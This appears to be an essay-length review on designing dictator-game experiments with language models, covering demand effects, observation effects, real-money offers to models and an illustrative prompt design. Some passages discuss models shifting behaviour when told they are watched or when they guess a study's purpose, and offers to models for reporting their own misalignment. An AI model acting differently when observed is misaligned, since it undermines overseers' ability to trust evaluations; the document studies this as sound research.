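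One experiment used outcomes that the models had already ranked as rewards. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. If the models wanted the outcomes they had ranked highly, they should have done better work for them. Judges who saw only the texts preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

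The models could have done better, since urging them to try hard produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time. Calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time, which fits the role-play explanation well.

The test has two weaknesses. The sponsor didn't exist, and a model might have ignored the reward because the story was implausible. The task was also to write an essay, whereas the dictator in a dictator game does something closer to choosing between two outcomes. The models did write worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore consequences entirely.

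In one of Chen's tests, a rival group persecuted the agent's group, and the agent could move to a neutral third group. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra never said they would leave, but they always left when offered the move for three of their ten points. A revealed-preference economist would give more weight to that choice than to what the models said. But the offer itself may have suggested leaving, even though having to give up points normally discourages people from doing so. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents in most models never gave up points to leave when nobody had persecuted them.

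The revealed-preference answer seems good enough for predicting what a model will do in similar prompts. It doesn't justify treating the dollars as a measure of sacrifice. If a model gives $40 instead of $30 when the prompt includes a sentence about an observer, its behaviour has changed, but we can't conclude that approval is worth $10 to it.

### Choices with real consequences

Researchers can instead measure something a model uses up, such as its attempts at a task. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts how many times models try to send 0.01 bitcoin to a recipient before giving up. They made more attempts for recipients they had said they liked. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient. This suggests that stated preferences can affect effort in some settings, although repeating a command is a much simpler kind of effort than writing a better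 essay.

A few researchers have also paid out real money. Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025) quotes an account of how $4,000 promised to Claude was spent. The model's requests guided the donations, which included $2,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI and $1,500 for an animal charity fund. The offer rewarded Claude for openly objecting to its training. When the prompt already promised to pass Claude's objections to Anthropic's model welfare lead, adding the money hardly changed how often it objected.

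Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, offered fourteen models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. Only two models, both Gemini, claimed a reward. At the models' request, the researchers donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ran tests for bias in Gemini 2.0 Flash.

During testing, Finlinson and West put a notice at the top of the prompt saying that they wouldn't actually pay. The models appeared to behave similarly with and without it. This is one of the few comparisons between real and hypothetical rewards for models, but it was informal and the researchers don't give figures.

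Neither offer involved dividing money with another player, and no one seems to have published a dictator game in which a model's choice determines a real payment. Paying would not be enough by itself, because a real reward can affect the choice only if the model has some reason to believe in it. If two models receive the same prompt and the researcher secretly pays out for only one, the payment can't make their answers differ. Finlinson and West tried to give the model a reason to believe in the reward by linking to a public record of past payments.

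The researcher would also need to reward the model for the money it keeps. One option is to send that money to a charity the model has ranked highly and the money it gives away to one it has ranked lower. Keeping money would then not be selfish, so the game would be a poor measure of generosity. It could still test the effect of being watched if the researcher promised in one version of the prompt to publish the donations under the model's name, and in another to keep them private.

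## Demand effects and a design that isolates them

If a model gives more when the prompt promises to publish its donations, the reason could be that somebody will see its choice or that it has inferred what the researcher is studying. Economists have the same problem with human participants. One way to deal with it is to tell participants outright what result to expect and measure how much that changes their choices.

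### Telling people the expected result

Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, defines demand effects as changes in behaviour due to cues about what counts as appropriate. The cause can be social, such as pressure from the experimenter, or purely cognitive, as when participants use the cues to make sense of an unfamiliar task. This definition includes norm cues, but it still helps to separate them from other demand effects, because someone who is told the hypothesis no longer has to guess it but may still respond to a reminder to share.

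According to Zizzo, demand effects are usually a problem only when they push behaviour in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Suppose every dictator gives an extra $5 because the game is obviously about sharing. The average gift is $5 too high, but the difference between a watched and an unwatched game is still correct. If only the watched game is obviously about sharing, the extra $5 looks like an effect of being watched.

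de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, express this as a sum. For an observation experiment, it becomes

measured difference = true effect + demand effect when watched − demand effect when unwatched.

They give the example of a dictator with $10 who would naturally give $4, whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. When the recipient knows, the dictator guesses that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5. When the recipient doesn't know, the dictator guesses that the experimenter wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment then shows a $5 effect, although the true effect is zero.

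Zizzo recommends making a study's purpose hard to guess without lying about it. De Quidt and colleagues instead created demand effects on purpose, in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and eleven tasks. In the weak version, they told participants "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give more, or less, than they normally would. In the strong version, they told them "You will do us a favor if you" give more, or less. Both forms of the weak message were honest, because the researchers expected each to influence the people who read it.

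| Role | Weak, less | Weak, more | Strong, less | Strong, more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: share of $1 given | 31.8% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 43.4% |
| Trust game investor: share of $1 sent | 43.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% | 53.5% |
| Trustee: average amount returned | $0.35 | $0.40 | $0.29 | $0.47 |

Across the eleven tasks, the gap between "more" and "less" averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak sentences and 0.6 with the strong ones. Trustees responded most, with gaps of 0.29 and 1.06, so this check is even more important in a trust game than in a dictator game.

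These gaps limit how large the hidden demand effect can be if two assumptions hold. People must not, on the whole, do the opposite of what the experimenter asks, and the explicit sentence must be at least as informative as any hint already in the instructions. The average gift that people would make without any wish to please the experimenter then lies between the "less" and "more" averages.

With no sentence about expectations, dictators in the strong experiment gave 28.2%. Under these assumptions, their natural gift was at least 25.1%, so a wish to please the experimenter by being generous added at most about 3 percentage points. The double-blind games of Hoffman and colleagues lowered giving by much more. Secrecy may have removed something other than a demand effect, such as dictators' concern for their image. But the economist George Loewenstein suggested that the response to secrecy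 could itself have been a demand effect.

The first assumption seems to hold for people. When de Quidt and colleagues had participants make the same decision without and then with a strong request to move in one direction, about 65% moved that way, 30% didn't move and only 5% moved the other way. People also responded to such requests about equally whether the money was real or hypothetical, so the fact that models aren't paid isn't by itself a reason to expect larger demand effects in them.

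Later evidence on people is mostly reassuring. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that demand effects probably have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* covers 2,254 participants and includes a dictator game.

### Why models are a harder case

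This reassurance doesn't carry over to chat models, because their training rewards guessing what users want. A model may treat "we expect more giving" as part of the task, whereas a person can ignore it. The difference in giving between prompts that say "more" and prompts that say "less" could then be larger than almost any observation effect.

In a text-only game, the mention of an observer and the researcher's requests both reach the model as text in the prompt. In a human experiment, a second person can sit down in the room without the instructions mentioning them, but in a text-only game the researcher has to write that somebody is watching, and the model has to interpret why the prompt includes this. It may be impossible to present an observer without also giving a possible hint about what behavior the researcher expects.

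It is also less clear what the method would measure in a language model. With people, de Quidt and colleagues want to find the choice someone would make if they had no wish to please the experimenter. A chat model learned much of its behaviour from human ratings, so it may have no such underlying choice. A researcher can still ask the more modest question of whether the sentence about an observer has an effect beyond that of an openly stated expectation.

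We also can't assume that models move in the requested direction. The models that Han and colleagues tested sometimes cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. A persona isn't quite the same as a stated expectation, but a researcher should check the direction of the effect before calculating any limits.

A reassuring sentence in the prompt doesn't eliminate demand effects either. In an earlier version of their paper, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) consider instructions such as "there are no right or wrong answers". In their model, participants weigh such an instruction against what they already guessed the experimenter wanted, so the guess usually still influences their behavior somewhat.

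A person who plays both a watched and an unwatched game can compare them and guess the study's purpose. With a model, a researcher can prevent this comparison by running each version in a new conversation, where the model has no memory of the others.

### What else a model infers

Hiding the purpose of an experiment from a model can cause a different problem. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and decide whether to buy a product at a given price. They used 40 products, including Coca-Cola, and eleven prices for each, from zero to twice the normal price. The model answered 50 times at each price, and the researchers never told it that they were varying the price.

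Gui and Toubia also gave the same choices to a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as the price rose, whereas the model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when the unusual case of a free product was excluded.

To find out why, they had the model fill in missing details of the scene. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and a competing product, and a longer time until the expiry date. This is sensible if the price is a clue about the shop, but the researchers wanted to know what happens when only the price changes.

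In the notation of causal inference, the researchers wanted P(purchase | do(price)), the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price. The prompt could equally be read as a request for P(purchase | price), the chance of a purchase among shoppers who happen to encounter that price. These have different correct answers, so no model, however capable, can give both from the same prompt.

A sentence about an observer can also change what a model infers about the rest of the situation. People might divide money in front of a witness in a laboratory, at a charity event or during a family dispute, so the model might infer that the recipient is needier, that the players know each other or that others have been generous. It could then give more even if being watched had no effect of its own.

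Researchers could specify all of these details in the prompt, but doing so can distort the model's choices. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers don't all compare prices so strictly. In another test, describing the shoppers in more detail improved the predictions at first and then made them worse, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to traits that rarely affect a purchase. A dictator prompt stating that the recipient isn't poor, isn't a friend and won't learn the giver's name could likewise lead the model to give too much weight to poverty, friendship and names.

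### Revealing the design

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt states that the price comes from a random draw, gives the range, and adds that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. This reduced the prediction error for every GPT model they tested, by 1% to over 60%.

For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between the model's purchase rates and people's fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still poor. Answering 50% for every product and price would give an average gap of at most 0.5, so the original prompt did worse than a constant answer. Training the model further on the human survey helped much more. For product groups left out of that training, the gap fell to 0.134 without any mention of the design, and to 0.113 when both the training and test prompts revealed it.

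The revised prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement could come from asking the model to predict a customer's behavior instead of acting as one. A prompt that kept the customer role and changed only by revealing the random draw would help separate the two effects.

This matters for observation experiments because an expert's prediction about a human dictator isn't the model's own choice. Revealing the design therefore suits researchers who use models to simulate people better than those who study the models themselves. It also causes a bigger problem in a dictator game than in a shopping experiment. Few people would think less of a shopper for not buying a bottle of cola, but a model told that the experiment is about observers and generosity can easily guess the expected result.

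A compromise would be to tell the model that several details of the prompt, including the amount, the setting and who can see the choice, were drawn at random. This is true, makes the observer less conspicuous and gives the model less reason to infer the rest of the scene from the observer's presence. It resembles Zizzo's idea of hiding a study's purpose without deception. A researcher could run the main comparison with and without this notice. If the observation effect appeared only without the notice, inferences about the scene would be a likely cause.

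The 2025 guidelines by Wang and colleagues don't settle which approach is better. The principles they take from human experiments include avoiding deception, minimising demand effects and checking that participants understand the instructions. These principles can conflict. For example, asking participants who will see the gift checks their understanding but also draws attention to the observer. Wang and colleagues' own experiments don't test stated expectations.

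Their review also found little agreement on more basic matters. Of twelve published studies, five used a temperature of 1 and three used 0, and only four reported how many invalid answers they received. An observation experiment should report invalid answers for each version of the prompt, because if a model refuses more often when told it is being watched, the gifts it does make would be unrepresentative.

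### An illustrative dictator game

The following design is an illustration, and nobody has run it. The basic prompt gives the model $100, lets it share any amount with an anonymous participant who has no say in the split, and asks for one whole number. Each version adds one sentence or option to this prompt.

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Neutral | "The room where this game takes place has a blue carpet." |
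| Observed | "A visitor who takes no further part will see your choice." |
| Not observed | "A visitor who takes no further part will not see your choice." |
| Admirer of keeping | "A visitor who admires people that keep money will see your choice." |
| Expect more | "We expect participants who read this to give more than usual." |
| Expect less | "We expect participants who read this to give less than usual." |
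| Exit | The model may take $90 and leave, and the recipient will never learn of the game |
| Private exit | The same option, but the recipient never learns of the game even if the model stays |

The "not observed" version says only that the visitor will not see the choice. A promise that nobody will see it would be false, since the researcher reads every answer. The researcher should also recruit a real visitor and show them the choices whenever the prompt says the visitor will see them.

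The next table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. "Up" and "down" mean that the average gift is above or below the baseline, and the exit rows show whether the model stays.

| Version | Other-regarding preference | Image concern | Strategic reputation | Norm cue | Demand effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Observed | Same | Up | Same | Up | Up |
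| Not observed | Same | Same or down | Same | Up | Either way |
| Admirer of keeping | Same | Down | Same | Either way | Down |
| Expect more | Same | Same | Same | Same | Up |
| Expect less | Same | Same | Same | Same | Down |
| Exit | Stays | Sometimes leaves | Stays | Stays | Sometimes leaves |
| Private exit | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Sometimes leaves |

The strategic reputation explanation predicts no change in giving, because the visitor can't reward or punish the model. The researcher could test this explanation directly by adding another visitor who will later decide whether to invest money with the model. If the model gave more only with that visitor, the most likely reason would be that it was calculating the consequences.

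A norm cue should work whenever the prompt mentions someone seeing the choice, even if it says that no one will. If the "observed" and "not observed" prompts both raised giving by $10 and the carpet prompt didn't, the mention of observation would matter more than whether anyone was watching. The admirer prompt is harder to interpret. If it lowered giving, that would count against a simple link between observers and generosity. But image concern and a demand effect both predict that result, the latter because the sentence also suggests which answer the researcher has in mind.

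The predictions for the two stated expectations assume that the model doesn't treat the researcher as an audience. If it does, image concern also predicts that the model will respond to those expectations. Image concern and demand effects then partly overlap, since trying to look good to the researcher is one way of trying to please them.

### Reading the results

In this invented example, the model gives $40 on average at baseline and $50 when the visitor is watching. It gives $34 when the researcher expects less and $52 when the researcher expects more.

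The observation effect is $10, smaller than the $12 effect of plainly stating that the researcher expects more giving. If the model treated the visitor as a slightly weaker hint that more giving is expected, it would give about $50 even with no concern for what the visitor thinks. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

To put limits on the observation effect, de Quidt and colleagues' method requires both stated expectations in the observed version too. If a⁻ is the average gift with "expect less" and a⁺ the average with "expect more", the true effect lies between

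a⁻(observed) − a⁺(baseline) and a⁺(observed) − a⁻(baseline).

Suppose the observed version produces $45 with "expect less" and $56 with "expect more". The effect of observation is then somewhere between $45 − $52 = −$7 and $56 − $34 = $22, a range that includes zero.

The first four figures already showed that these limits would include zero. If "expect less" doesn't raise giving, then giving in the observed version can't exceed $50 when that sentence is added, so the lower limit can't be higher than $50 − $52 = −$2.

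The result would be clearer with a less suggestible model. Suppose the averages were still $40 and $50, but the stated expectations moved the baseline only to $39 or $42 and the observed version only to $48 or $51. The limits would then be $48 − $42 = $6 and $51 − $39 = $12. Demand effects could account for at most $4 of the $10 increase.

For a highly suggestible model, comparing versions with the same stated expectation is more useful. In the first example, the visitor raises the gift from $34 to $45 when the researcher expects less, and from $52 to $56 when the researcher expects more. If the visitor mattered only as a clue to what the researcher wanted, stating the expectation should make that clue redundant, and both differences should be close to zero. They average $7.50, which would be decent evidence that the visitor sentence had some other effect.

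This reasoning holds only if the model takes the explicit statement as settling what the researcher wants. If the model treats the visitor as a further hint, the visitor could still raise giving through a demand effect. The strong wording, which describes the choice as a favour to the researcher, is therefore better for this comparison.

### Leaving the game and choosing not to look

The exit versions test image concern differently, because a model that only maximized its own payoff would not take $90 and leave. People in the human experiments left mainly when staying would reveal the game to the recipient. If a model did the same, the recipient's knowledge would be the likely cause, though the model might be responding to the recipient's disappointment rather than protecting its own image.

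If the model left equally often in both versions, that would suggest it leaves because the prompt offers an exit. Chen's agents, who could give up points to leave their group, may have left for the same reason.

No published study seems to have let a model exit a dictator game or play the hidden-payoff game, in which a player can choose not to learn what the recipient will get. Both would be easy to build. For the hidden-payoff game, a researcher could give the model a free tool that reveals the recipient's payoff, then count how often the model uses it before choosing between $6 and $5 for itself.

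A model might always use the tool simply because developers train models to use available tools. The comparison should therefore include a tool that reveals something irrelevant, such as the recipient's seat number. The researcher could also vary whether the model is told that the visitor will see if the model looked, or will see only its final choice. If the model is concerned about its image, it should look more often in the first case.

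### Wordings, models and guesses about the purpose

Results from a single set of sentences could depend too much on the wording. "Visitor" might suggest a school inspection, and "admires" might affect the model's choices more than who is watching. The researcher could write ten versions of the whole set, calculate the observation effect for each, and treat the ten results as the data.

Suppose those ten effects average $10 with a standard deviation of $12. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect across wordings is then about $1 to $19. If most of the variation comes from the wording, asking the model the same ten questions thousands more times would narrow this interval only slightly.

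The design needs several models, including at least one that normally gives less than half. A base model and its instruction-tuned version would be particularly useful, because training on human ratings is a likely source of demand effects. If so, the instruction-tuned version should respond more strongly to the stated expectations. The experiment needs 27,500 short answers, with 50 for each combination of five models, ten wordings and eleven versions of the game (the nine in the table and the two that add expectations to the observed game).

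The researcher should also ask each model what it thinks the study is about. De Quidt and colleagues asked participants whether the researchers wanted to find high or low choices. The weak and strong sentences changed these guesses about equally, but the strong ones changed behaviour much more. A participant's guess therefore doesn't show how much that guess affects their behaviour.

Researchers should ask a model what the study is looking for in a new conversation that contains the same game prompt but no earlier choice to justify. Suppose the model answers that the researcher wants high giving, and does so in half of the baseline conversations and 90% of those with the visitor. A demand effect would then be a serious possibility. If the gifts changed but the guesses didn't, a demand effect would be less likely, though a hint can influence a model's choice without showing up in its answers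 about the study.

The same conversations could include blanks like those Gui and Toubia used, for the model to fill in with how much other participants gave, how poor the recipient is and whether the players will meet. Differences between its answers with and without the visitor would show what else the sentence about the visitor had changed. Editing the model's test awareness internally could be a further check, since it leaves the wording unchanged.
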